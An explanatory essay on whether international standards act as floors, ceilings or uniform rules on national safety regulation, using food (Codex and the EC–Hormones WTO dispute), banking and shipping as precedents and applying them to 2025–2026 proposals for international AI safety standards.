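# International standards as floors or ceilings on national safety rules

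## What makes a standard a floor or a ceiling

An international standard is a specification that officials or experts from many countries have agreed on. Such standards cover matters like the pesticide residue that may remain on fruit, the capital a bank must hold against losses, and the safety equipment a ship must carry. National rules on the same matters are often stricter or looser than the international standard, and how the law treats the stricter ones varies by field. A bank supervisor may generally go beyond the international minimum as it sees fit, while a food regulator that goes further can be asked by other governments for its scientific reasons. Governments and standards bodies are now writing standards for artificial intelligence (AI), and the older fields give some evidence of how those standards could affect national safety rules.

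A floor is a standard that national rules may exceed but may not fall below. A ceiling is a standard that national rules may not exceed, or may exceed only if the state meets a legal test. If a state can pass that test by giving a required justification, such as a risk assessment, the standard is a conditional ceiling. A uniform rule allows no departure in either direction, which European lawyers call maximum harmonisation. Stringency is how much a rule requires of those it binds.

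American lawyers also use "floor" and "ceiling" to describe preemption, the displacement of state or local law by federal law. A memo by ChangeLab Solutions, a nonprofit that works on public health law, gives the federal Clean Water Act as an example of a floor. The act displaces state pollution standards weaker than the federal one but allows stricter ones, which states have adopted. Under a federal ceiling, states may not add their own protections.

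The legal scholar William Buzbee argued in *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007) that federal floors and ceilings differ in more than direction. A floor leaves state regulators and courts free to add to the federal rule, while a ceiling stops all of them at once, which is why he preferred to call it a "unitary federal choice". Legislatures are slow, agencies rely on outdated information, and regulated industries can capture their regulators, so he worried that if one institution decides for everybody, no one else can correct a bad decision. Advocates of free markets reply that ceilings are attractive because they are final, which lets manufacturers plan around one known rule. In *Federal Floors, Ceilings, and the Benefits of Federalism's Institutional Diversity* (2008), Buzbee accepted that ceilings are sometimes justified. His argument is also stronger for common rules that turn out too weak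 than for those that turn out too strict, because a state can't loosen a floor it finds wasteful any more than it can tighten a ceiling it finds dangerous.

Ceilings of the kind Buzbee described often amount to a single uniform rule. An international ceiling, however, can leave countries free to do less, so ceilings and uniform rules need separate names at the international level.

### Four countries and one standard

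Suppose four countries regulate the same product, and a single number measures how strict each country's rules are. Without an international standard, they would choose 2, 4, 6 and 9. An international body then adopts a standard of 5.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Country D | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 5.25 | 2 |
| Floor at 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 6.25 | 5 |
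| Ceiling at 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Uniform rule at 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Conditional ceiling at 5, only D justifies its rule | 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

The standard is 5 in every case, but average stringency ranges from 4 when it is a ceiling to 6.25 when it is a floor. A uniform rule lowers the average slightly, from 5.25 to 5, but raises the weakest country from 2 to 5. For some risks that is the better result, because harm that starts in the laxest country may spread to others. The effect of a conditional ceiling depends on which countries pass the test. If C and D both pass, all four countries return to their preferred levels and the average is again 5.25.

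The example holds the standard at 5 whatever its legal effect, but real negotiators would not. Country A can agree to a ceiling of 5 without changing its rules, but a floor of 5 would force it to more than double its stringency. If the body decides by consensus, A can hold out for a floor of 3. The four countries would then end at 3, 4, 6 and 9, with a mean of 5.5, which would remove most of the gain from having a floor. The example also assumes that D still wants 9 after its neighbours settle on 5, and that every country enforces what it enacts. It gives small and large countries equal weight and puts all rules on one scale, although one government may test finished products while another licenses the factories. A higher number is also not always better, because stringency has drawbacks.

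### Three standard-setting bodies

The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets food standards, and "Codex" can mean either the Commission or its standards. Two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), established the Commission, which first met in 1963. It has 189 members, according to Codex Alimentarius' *About Codex*: 188 countries and the European Union. Its texts cover particular foods as well as additives, contaminants, hygiene, labelling, and residues of pesticides and veterinary drugs. All of these texts are voluntary, and according to *About Codex texts*, no authority can enforce them until a country puts them into its own law.

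The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards for matters such as bank capital, the funding from shareholders that absorbs a bank's losses. Its 45 members, from 28 jurisdictions, are central banks and bank supervisors rather than governments as such. The Committee's *Charter* describes the standards as minimum requirements that members may exceed. Under the charter, members decide by consensus and their decisions have no legal force, but they commit to apply the standards at home by an agreed date and to let other members review how well they have done it. The charter is not a treaty, and the Committee has no legal personality, as *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* points out. Even so, countries outside the membership have widely adopted its standards.

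The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency for ship safety and for pollution from ships. It has 176 member states, according to IMO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and works mainly through treaties, which it calls conventions. There are more than 50 conventions and other agreements, according to IMO's *Conventions*. A convention binds only the states that accept it, but technical amendments take effect on a set date unless enough states object, a procedure called tacit acceptance. Blocking an amendment to most of the technical annexes to the 1974 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) takes objections from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. Under the older procedure, states had to actively accept each change, and none of the amendments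 adopted between 1966 and 1973 to the previous SOLAS convention received enough acceptances. The IMO has no enforcement powers, and enforcement falls chiefly to the flag state, the country that registers the ship.

### Where the legal effect comes from

Whether a standard works as a floor or a ceiling usually depends far more on the treaty or statute that refers to it than on the standard's own wording. A voluntary standard binds nobody on its own. A national regulation, which may copy a standard word for word, binds the firms and people under that country's law. A treaty binds governments and can attach consequences to a standard that another body wrote.

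Under the treaties of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a standard that no company has to follow can limit what a state may enact. The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (the TBT Agreement), which covers rules for goods, defines a "technical regulation" as a document with which compliance is mandatory and a "standard" as one with which it is not. Yet Article 2.4 requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be an ineffective or inappropriate means to a legitimate objective. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows the international standard and serves an objective named in the treaty, such as human safety or national security, is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a complaining government may try to rebut the presumption.

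Food safety rules fall under a separate treaty, the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement)* (1994), in force since 1 January 1995. From that date, a food safety rule that conformed to Codex was presumed legal, while a stricter one needed a justification. Codex texts from the 1970s and 1980s could gain this legal effect without the Commission revising them.

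Fontanelli (2011), in *ISO and Codex Standards and International Trade Law*, concludes from the two treaties that WTO law uses international standards as a ceiling on protection rather than a floor, contrary to the spirit in which their drafters wrote them, and treats them as an agreed measure of the least trade-restrictive way to regulate. The treaties' presumptions partly support this reading, because they protect a government that matches the standard and leave a government that goes beyond it to defend its rules. But both treaties recognise in their preambles that countries may protect health and safety, and the SPS Agreement expressly permits stricter food rules that meet its conditions. "Conditional ceiling" is therefore more accurate than "ceiling", and how much it restrains a government depends on how hard the conditions are to meet.

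The Basel standards have no comparable treaty behind them. A bank supervisor that sets stricter rules breaks no trade commitment, so the standards work in practice as the minimums the charter says they are. The charter's wording might do little to protect stricter national rules if governments signed a trade treaty that made the Basel ratios the benchmark for acceptable bank rules. In shipping, the standard is often itself a treaty, and a government has to check each convention to learn whether it may set stricter rules.

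Law is also only one of the things that keep national rules from falling below a standard or rising above it. A standard is a practical floor if states could lawfully ignore it but would be worse off if they did. The Basel standards seem to be an example, since countries that never joined the Committee have adopted them. Shipping provides another. IMO's *Implementation, Control and Coordination* describes how many conventions allow governments to inspect foreign ships in their harbours and detain substandard ones until the owners repair them. A flag state that neglects its duties cannot protect its ships from these inspections and detentions.

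A practical ceiling arises where states may lawfully exceed a standard but the disadvantages deter them. *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* (2026), a study in a series from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), compares the requirements for 29 of the world's most important banks. It reports that differences in how jurisdictions apply Basel III, the current set of international banking standards, have fed perceptions of an uneven playing field and become central to debates about competitiveness. Such complaints give a strict supervisor a reason to lower its requirements toward the minimum, though they do not prove that any supervisor has done so. Conversely, a legal ceiling has no practical effect if no other government complains when a state exceeds it.

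### Why states want common rules

One motive is the cost of trading under many different rules. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) argues that separate national requirements for AI raise compliance costs, slow adoption and hinder work across borders. The Chamber represents businesses, and its paper does not estimate the cost. In the four-country example, this motive favours a ceiling. A firm that builds its product to level 5 can sell it in all four countries if 5 is a ceiling, but if 5 is a floor, the firm must still reach 9 to sell in Country D, as it would with no standard. This helps explain why treaties written to free trade require the stricter country to justify its rules.

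Competitive pressure works in the opposite direction. If one country lets its banks hold less capital, those banks can lend more cheaply, and other governments come under pressure to relax their own rules. The Basel Committee says its first capital accord, in 1988, came from a resolve to halt the erosion of capital standards, and aimed both to make the banking system more stable and to remove a source of competitive inequality between countries. The BIS now credits the common baseline in Basel III with preventing a race to the bottom. A floor is enough for stability, but equal competition calls for something closer to a uniform rule, because a bank in Country D is still at a disadvantage even if every country meets the floor. The complaints of an uneven playing field come from that second aim.

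Some harms also cross borders on their own. Oil from a badly kept tanker can wash up on the coast of a country that never inspected the ship. IMO's *Maritime Safety* says the best way to improve safety at sea is through regulations that all shipping nations follow. On this reasoning, the laxest country matters most, and a floor is the natural remedy. But shipowners also want uniform rules, because a ship cannot change its hull at every port. *Shipping regulation*, from the World Shipping Council, an industry association, warns that conflicting national rules would cause commercial distortion and administrative confusion.

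All of these motives are present in AI, and they support different kinds of standard. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* urges governments to cooperate to keep rules for the digital economy from fragmenting, which a ceiling or a uniform rule would do better than a floor. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have already published a voluntary standard, ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI systems and their risks. The International Chamber of Commerce wants lawmakers to refer to standards of this sort, and suggests that they could accept conformity with a standard as sufficient to meet a legal requirement. A country that did so would be setting itself a ceiling on that point, because its regulator could ask nothing more of a firm that conformed.

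A standard for the safety of the most capable AI systems might specify how developers must test a model before release, or which test results should prevent its release. Governments that agreed on the content would still have to decide what a stricter country may do. The standard could raise requirements in countries that now require little of developers, or cap them in countries that want to require more.

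## What governments, firms and researchers want from an international AI standard

Most governments that call for an international AI standard have not said whether a stricter country could keep its own rules. In September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. Frontier models are the most capable AI systems of their time. The signatories want common standards, shared reporting of serious safety incidents, and perhaps a new international institution that could set standards and help verify compliance. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* does not mention countries that want stricter rules. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, did not sign.

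Supporters of an international standard often want it for different reasons. The European Parliament wants a minimum standard, while business groups want one rule for every market. Critics of digital trade agreements fear that international commitments will limit what regulators can do. The US government opposes any new global governance of AI.

### A minimum that countries may exceed

The European Parliament made the clearest request for a floor in *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy*, a trade policy resolution adopted on 20 May 2026. The Parliament asked the European Commission, which negotiates trade agreements for the EU, to work towards a "global minimum floor of protections" against the most serious AI risks. Beyond that floor, it wants a coalition of like-minded partners to move faster on safety, transparency, accountability and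 fundamental rights.

The Parliament's main reason is that advanced AI systems create problems across borders, so strict rules at home only partly protect Europeans. Two tiers also help with the bargaining problem in the four-country example. If Country A holds out for a floor of 3, Countries C and D can still agree on a higher one. Without the coalition, the pace would depend on the least willing government.

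The European Parliament wants to promote the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, as an international benchmark and hopes for a "global level playing field". A floor close to the AI Act would add little to the obligations of companies that already comply with it, but a good deal to those of competitors that do not sell in Europe.

The resolution does not bind the Commission, and the forums it suggests for building the floor have little power over governments. They include the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose AI principles are voluntary, and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, whose ethics framework is also voluntary. The Parliament wants to help partner countries with training, computing power and testing, but it proposes no penalty for a country that stays below the floor.

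### Certifying countries rather than companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a way to enforce a minimum, which they call jurisdictional certification. An international body would certify states, not companies or individual models. The scheme leaves out AI that governments build for military, intelligence and similar purposes, and it concentrates on models capable enough to threaten public safety. It would work like this:

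1. States agree on minimum standards for regulating advanced AI and create an International AI Organization.
2. Each state applies the standards through its own law and its own regulator. The international body does not have to deal with developers directly, which makes it less likely that their secrets will leak.
3. The organization checks each state's system of regulation and certifies the states that comply. It could also monitor companies on behalf of states that want the help.
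4. Participating states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those states.
5. After a transition period, a state must have these trade restrictions in its own law to qualify for certification.

The last requirement is there because sanctions are costly to impose, and each country would rather leave the cost to others. A country that stopped enforcing the restrictions would risk losing its own certificate and its access to the other members' markets, so states that wanted to stop would have to coordinate. Trager and colleagues borrowed parts of the design from the IMO, the International Civil Aviation Organization, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. They suggest that a small group of states could start the scheme and admit others later.

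Because the standards are minimums, a certified state could presumably regulate its own developers more strictly. It is less clear whether it could hold imports to the same rules. Suppose the certification standard is 5, Country D requires 9, and a developer in Country C, which requires 6, wants to sell a model in D. If certification is only a necessary condition for trade, D can refuse the model. If certification guarantees access, D has to admit it, and D's stricter rule applies only to its own developers. Trager and colleagues describe certification as a requirement for trading AI products "freely", which fits either arrangement. The difference is large for a strict country, since much of the AI its citizens use may come from abroad.

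The import ban would also be difficult to enforce. A customs officer can't tell from a shipment of medicine or car parts which AI system the designers used. Chips are easier to track, and Belfield's (2024) *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* relies mainly on controlling them. He proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to harmonise and monitor national regimes. Only countries with a certified regime could import advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each export-controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. His plan assumes that progress in AI will keep depending on ever more computing power, and he accepts that the plan would be much less compelling if developers found ways to do more with less. Both schemes would need the countries that design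 and make advanced chips, above all the United States, to take part.

### One rule for every market

A floor would still leave companies facing different national rules, so the International Chamber of Commerce wants regional AI standards to be fully compatible with international ones and identical wherever possible. It asks governments to put globally recognised, industry-led standards ahead of strictly national or regional approaches.

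The Chamber's main example is Europe. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Companies that follow the official European standards will be presumed to comply with the act, but those that follow an ISO/IEC standard will not, unless the European bodies recognise it. A developer might therefore have to document the same risk controls twice, in slightly different ways. The Chamber argues that such duplication particularly burdens small firms, which rarely have staff to follow several sets of standards.

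This argument is good where two sets of rules aim at the same level of safety by different methods, because a common method would save money without reducing protection. It is less persuasive where Europe wants a higher level of safety. The Chamber accepts that standards cannot extend regulation or replace the role of governments, that they often come from the needs of companies rather than regulators, and that they are often written slowly compared with how fast AI changes. These are reasons for a government to be careful about the Chamber's suggestion that meeting a standard could be enough to satisfy the law.

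Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, agree with the Chamber about the problem but would leave the level of protection to each country. They argue that fragmented rules act as a trade barrier, since one country may class a system as low risk and another may class it as high risk. They propose a machine-readable "nutrition label" that would report an AI system's bias, energy use and training data origins in a standard format. Each regulator would apply its own legal thresholds to the same label. They compare it to the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, which became a common requirement through US government purchasing rather than a treaty.

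Separating the measurement of a risk from the decision about how much of it to accept is appealing, but may be harder for frontier safety. The proposed label does not measure whether a model could escape human control or help somebody build a biological weapon. Regulators may also disagree about which tests reveal such dangers. A country that thinks the common test misses something will want to add its own, and the developer will again have to test twice.

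Some support for common standards is motivated more by concern about danger than by compliance costs. At a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and assessing their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said Britain would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*. A "single set" suggests uniform rules, but it could equally be a set of minimums.

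### Trade commitments that tie regulators' hands

Other critics worry more about trade agreements that never mention AI safety than about safety standards. An article in the online publication Bot Populi argues that an e-commerce agreement under negotiation among WTO members would have a lasting effect on governments' power to regulate AI. Its main argument is that no country has yet worked out adequate rules for AI, so governments that sign now may give up powers before they know they need them.

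The most direct example is that some digital trade proposals would prohibit governments from requiring companies to disclose their software's source code. An auditor may need that code to learn why an AI system rejects certain job applicants or how its safeguards work. The article also objects to the negotiating text's limits on government rules for electronic signatures and authentication, where AI is creating new opportunities for fraud. According to the article, existing laws might be safe under several of these clauses, but the position of future laws is unclear, which is a problem because most AI laws have yet to be written.

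The article considers the exceptions in trade agreements too narrow. It says, for instance, that the security exception covers only nuclear materials, military supplies and wartime policy, but the exception also covers other emergencies in international relations. A government might still struggle to justify routine testing of AI models as a response to such an emergency. The article gives no example of a trade agreement that has stopped an AI regulator from acting. It also attributes clauses on the free flow of data to earlier drafts, so the text was evidently open to change.

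These clauses would limit the tools a regulator can use without setting a maximum level of safety, but the effect may be much the same as setting one. Country D could be free to require 9 and still have no way to check whether a foreign developer has reached it.

The European Parliament is enthusiastic about international standards but has similar concerns. It wants digital trade agreements to protect regulatory autonomy and the technical access regulators need to enforce the AI Act. It also wants civil society groups and independent researchers to have access to source code, and asks the Commission to protect "policy space" for AI governance in any WTO text on e-commerce.

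Yet in the same resolution, the Parliament tells the Commission to use international standards and the TBT Agreement to keep differences between national rules from becoming an "unjustified trade barrier". Somebody has to decide which differences are justified. The Parliament seems to have foreign barriers to European exports in mind, but another government could call the AI Act an unjustified barrier too.

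### No new global governance for now

The US government objects to new global constraints on AI, regardless of whether they would act as floors or ceilings on national rules. Borenstein and Peltz reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He said the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits of the technology.

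There is a reasonable case for waiting. If AI brings better medicine or faster economic growth, rules that slow its development would delay those benefits. A rule that took dozens of governments several years to negotiate could also be out of date when it took effect, and changing it would take another negotiation. Even the European Parliament, which wants a floor, warns that premature or excessive regulation could harm innovation and investment. But waiting leaves countries exposed to harm that crosses borders in the meantime. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the same meeting that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua.

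The American position leaves room for some cooperation. Two days after Kratsios spoke, the White House announced that the United States and China would start a dialogue on AI and open a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Such a channel lets the two governments share information but does not set rules for how either regulates AI.

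Russia's deputy representative told the Security Council that each state should decide on its own controls and that international dialogue should proceed by consensus between governments, as 尚 and 谭 (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. That would leave each country free to make its rules as strict or as lax as it likes.

A strict country might welcome the lack of a new standard that others could use to challenge its rules, although existing standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 could still count under trade law.

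### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Chinese proposals generally put the United Nations at the centre. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international AI oversight within a UN framework. The Chinese government has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The most detailed Chinese-led proposal is the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, also one of Trager's co-authors.

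One proposal is for a UN platform, with a mandate from the General Assembly, that could set standards and oversee how countries apply them. International conventions could gradually make the standards obligatory. National governments would keep the main responsibility for regulating AI, and countries would recognise one another's standards. Mutual recognition would lower costs for developers, but it raises the same difficulty as certification. If Country D must accept a test that Country C considers sufficient, D's stricter rule may not apply to models from C.

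The World Internet Conference also criticises export controls and "small cliques" of countries that write exclusive rules. This criticism would apply to a chip embargo on uncertified states, and possibly to the European Parliament's coalition of like-minded partners. China may see a club of strict countries as a way to exclude it, even if the members see the club as a way to go beyond the floor.

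Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that governments should consider a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention, like the UN's climate convention, is a treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions but leaves much of the detail for later. Balakrishnan also raised the idea of an institution to set common technical standards. President Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a common legal framework for AI in his speech to the UN.

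Developers have proposed relying on governments' existing agencies or on the industry itself. OpenAI wants AI safety institutes around the world to help set standards through a centre in the US Commerce Department, and it wants a shared system for classifying incidents, as Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*. Washington may find this easier to accept because it would not require a new global institution. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the US regulator that oversees brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Security Council that governments should begin with narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

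On 9 November 2026 nine governments, including those of Britain, France, Japan and Canada, and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards. They also promised strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". This wording leaves a strict country fairly free to keep its own rules, since its authority could establish a demanding standard or decline to recognise a weak one. It does not specify what a developer should do when two authorities make different demands.

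| Proposal | Source | May members be stricter? |
|---|---|---|
| Certification of states | Trager and colleagues | Implied by the term "minimum standards" |
| International AI Agency with chip controls | Belfield | No statement in the outline of the agency |
| UN platform and conventions | World Internet Conference | No express right in the plan for the platform |
| Global floor and a stricter coalition | European Parliament | Yes |
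| Common label for AI systems | Wasi and colleagues | Yes, each country keeps its own legal thresholds |
| Common standards and a possible new institution | President of the Republic of Finland | No statement |
| UN framework convention | Garekar | No statement in the reported speech |
| Standards through AI safety institutes | Curi | No statement in the reported proposal |
| Common evaluation framework | Government.nl | No statement, but national authorities establish or recognise the standards |

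Only the European Parliament and Wasi and colleagues clearly allow stricter national rules, and neither has drafted a treaty. The others may have assumed that countries could set stricter rules. Vague wording also makes a text easier to sign, because governments that want a floor and governments that want a uniform rule can both support "common standards".

### Where the views part

Part of the disagreement is legal. The European Parliament seems to assume that governments can agree on a floor and rely on it to remain one. Critics of digital trade rules think a commitment in another agreement could still restrict regulators, regardless of the safety standard. A treaty clause that protects stricter rules might settle the matter, but only if it also took precedence over trade commitments.

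The views also differ on what a stricter country should have to prove. The country need not justify its rules if the standard is only a minimum, but it would have to give some justification if the aim is to remove "unjustified" differences. That could be hard for AI. The worst harms that regulators want to prevent have not happened, so a government would have to rely largely on tests, near misses and expert judgement. The Paris signatories plan to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a common format. Those results might help a strict country show that a model is dangerous, or help a developer show that the model has already passed every test the other countries require.

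The Parliament expects a group of ambitious countries to go beyond the agreed minimum together. They might, but complaints about competitiveness, like those in banking, could pull them back towards it. In his objection, Kratsios assumes that global governance would constrain developers, but it probably would only if the standard required more of them than national law already does. A weak standard would barely constrain American developers, and could mainly give companies in stricter countries an argument for looser rules.

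## Food: how trade law limits rules stricter than Codex

Food is the best-tested example of a conditional ceiling. Since 1995, exporting countries have repeatedly challenged strict national rules at the WTO, and its judges have had to decide how much justification such rules need. The best-known case concerned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, which Codex accepted and the EU banned. The EU lost in 1998, mainly because its evidence covered hormones in general rather than the small amounts left in meat, but it kept the ban.

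### How voluntary standards gained legal weight

In 1995 the WTO's SPS Agreement made Codex texts the reference point for judging national food rules, though the texts remained voluntary. An annex to the agreement, included in FAO's *Introducing the WTO SPS and TBT Agreements*, defines "international standards" for food safety as the ones Codex sets on additives, pesticide and veterinary drug residues, contaminants, sampling methods and hygiene. Other bodies have the same role for animal diseases and plant pests.

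The treaty also applied to rules that governments had adopted before it took effect. The EU argued that its 1981 and 1988 directives on hormones should be exempt from the new requirements. The WTO Appellate Body's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), usually called *EC–Hormones*, rejected this argument. The judges reasoned that the negotiators would have said so if they had wanted to exempt so many existing rules. The judges accepted that covering these rules could be a burden, since many old food laws now needed a scientific assessment to support them.

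In practice, the treaty constrains strict countries far more than lax ones. A country with looser limits than Codex lets more foreign food in, so exporters have little reason to complain. In the four-country example, Countries A and B could keep their rules at 2 and 4 with little risk of a WTO case, while Country D would have to be ready to defend its rule at 9.

### Article 3: copying, adapting or exceeding the standard

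Where an international standard exists, Article 3 gives a government three options. The simplest is to copy the standard, in which case the government's rule is presumed legal under Article 3.2.

Under Article 3.1, a government may base its rule on the standard, adopting only parts of it. The government then loses the presumption but faces no penalty. A complaining country must still present a *prima facie* case, meaning enough evidence and argument to win if the other side made no effective reply.

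A government that wants more protection than the standard provides relies on Article 3.3. It needs either a "scientific justification" or a level of protection that it has chosen in accordance with Article 5. The WTO Appellate Body found little practical difference between the two. A footnote to Article 3.3 defines scientific justification as something close to a risk assessment, and the article's last sentence requires every stricter rule to comply with the rest of the treaty. The Appellate Body acknowledged that the article was badly drafted. Country D therefore needs a risk assessment for its limit of 9 under either option.

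### Article 5: risk assessment and provisional rules

The treaty lets each country decide how much risk to accept, which it calls the country's "appropriate level of protection", and a country may be more cautious than Codex. But whether a risk exists is a matter of evidence. Article 5.1 requires a government to base its rule on a risk assessment "as appropriate to the circumstances". For food, this means evaluating the potential for harm to health from additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms. The government must take into account the available scientific evidence, how producers make the food and how inspectors test it.

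A rule based on a good risk assessment can still be unlawful. Article 5.5 of the SPS Agreement forbids a country from setting arbitrarily different levels of protection in different situations if the result is discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Article 5.6 forbids rules that restrict trade more than the chosen level of protection requires. To win under Article 5.6, a challenger has to identify another measure that is reasonably available, achieves the same protection and restricts trade significantly less.

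Article 5.7 is for cases where scientists know too little to assess the risk properly. A government may then adopt a provisional rule, provided that:

1. the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient;
2. the rule rests on the pertinent information that is available;
3. the government looks for the information it would need for a more objective assessment;
4. it reviews the rule within a reasonable time.

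A government can't use Article 5.7 to postpone research indefinitely, because it breaks the third condition if it adopts a provisional rule and then does no further research.

### The hormone ban

Some farmers give cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The EU, then called the European Communities at the WTO, began restricting the practice in 1981 but let member states keep allowing five of the hormones while it studied their effects. In 1988 it ended that exception, so farmers could no longer use the hormones for growth and nobody could sell meat, European or foreign, from animals treated for that purpose. The dispute covered six hormones: three natural ones (oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone) and three synthetic ones (trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate, or MGA).

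Codex members had adopted standards for all of these except MGA, after a divided vote. The standards set maximum residue limits for trenbolone and zeranol but treated a numerical limit as unnecessary for the natural hormones. They relied on assessments by the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) and assumed that farmers followed good veterinary practice. American and Canadian beef could therefore meet the Codex standards and still be illegal in Europe.

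The United States and Canada took the EU to the WTO in 1996. A panel, the WTO's equivalent of a trial court, ruled in their favour in August 1997. The panel read "based on" in Article 3.1 to mean the same as "conform to" in Article 3.2, so a national rule had to provide the same level of protection as Codex. It treated any stricter rule as an exception that the EU had the burden of justifying.

In January 1998 the WTO Appellate Body rejected the panel's reading, which would have made Codex nearly a uniform rule for food. It gave three reasons. The drafters had used different words in different places, presumably on purpose. They had also described common food rules as a goal for the future, not something governments had to achieve at once. Finally, the panel's reading would have turned Codex recommendations into binding law, which sovereign states would not have agreed to without much clearer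 language.

The judges concluded that a country's right to choose stricter protection is an "autonomous right" and not an exception to a general duty to follow Codex. Departing from Codex therefore did not by itself shift the burden of proof, and the United States and Canada had to make a case against the ban under each article before the EU had to answer. But the right was not absolute, because the EU still needed a risk assessment that supported the ban.

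### Why the ban failed anyway

The EU had plenty of scientific material. The judges asked whether this material had a "rational relationship" to the ban, meaning whether the science reasonably supported the ban.

Several of the reports had examined hormones as growth promoters, including a European expert report from 1982 and JECFA's reports from 1988 and 1989. They concluded that this use was safe, in most cases provided farmers followed good practice. The EU put more emphasis on a 1987 review by the International Agency for Research on Cancer and on articles by individual scientists. These showed that the hormones posed a general risk of cancer, but they did not examine residues in meat from cattle treated for growth, the risk the ban was meant to prevent. The WTO Appellate Body considered this evidence relevant but not specific enough.

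One of the panel's own scientific advisers, Dr Lucier, was more helpful to the EU. He estimated that about 110,000 of every million women in the United States, Canada and Europe would get breast cancer. One of those cases, he said, would come from eating meat that contained oestrogens used as growth promoters. In a footnote, the judges calculated that this could mean up to 371 cancers in an EU of 371 million people. (Dr Lucier's estimate was about women, so the number should be roughly half that.)

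The judges ruled against the ban despite the estimate. Dr Lucier had not carried out or supervised any research on residues in treated meat, and the judges would not let his opinion alone override studies that had examined those residues. They did not say that a risk of one in a million was too small to regulate.

The EU might have done better with an argument about misuse. The reassuring studies assumed good veterinary practice, but some farmers break the rules and inspectors don't catch them all. The panel had excluded this from risk assessment because it considered the control of abuse a matter of policy. The WTO Appellate Body disagreed, saying that a risk assessment can cover dangers in the real world as well as in the laboratory. The EU had not assessed this danger, though. A European Parliament inquiry had looked into it in the 1980s, but the EU gave the panel none of the original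 studies. A paper from a 1995 conference offered a framework for analysing misuse but did not measure how common it was.

The EU lost on MGA because it had almost no evidence. It argued that research on progesterone was relevant because MGA imitates progesterone, but it had no study showing how similar the two are. Its opponents, the United States and Canada, had some of the missing evidence, but they declined to submit their own assessments of MGA because the material was confidential. A government that regulates AI models could face a similar problem, since developers hold much of the evidence about what their models can do.

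The ban failed only because the EU had no risk assessment to support it. The panel had also found that the EU's levels of protection were arbitrary and led to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade, but the Appellate Body reversed that finding.

### What a strict country may rely on

*EC–Hormones* still gave strict regulators a good deal of freedom. A risk does not have to reach a minimum size or be expressed as a number. The treaty refers to the "potential" for harm, which the WTO Appellate Body took to mean a possibility, not a probability. The Appellate Body excluded only the theoretical doubt that remains because science can never prove a substance completely safe.

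A government may also act on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources, especially if the danger is life-threatening. It may use a risk assessment from another country or an international organisation instead of doing its own. The assessment must support the rule now, but the government does not have to prove that its officials read it before they made the rule.

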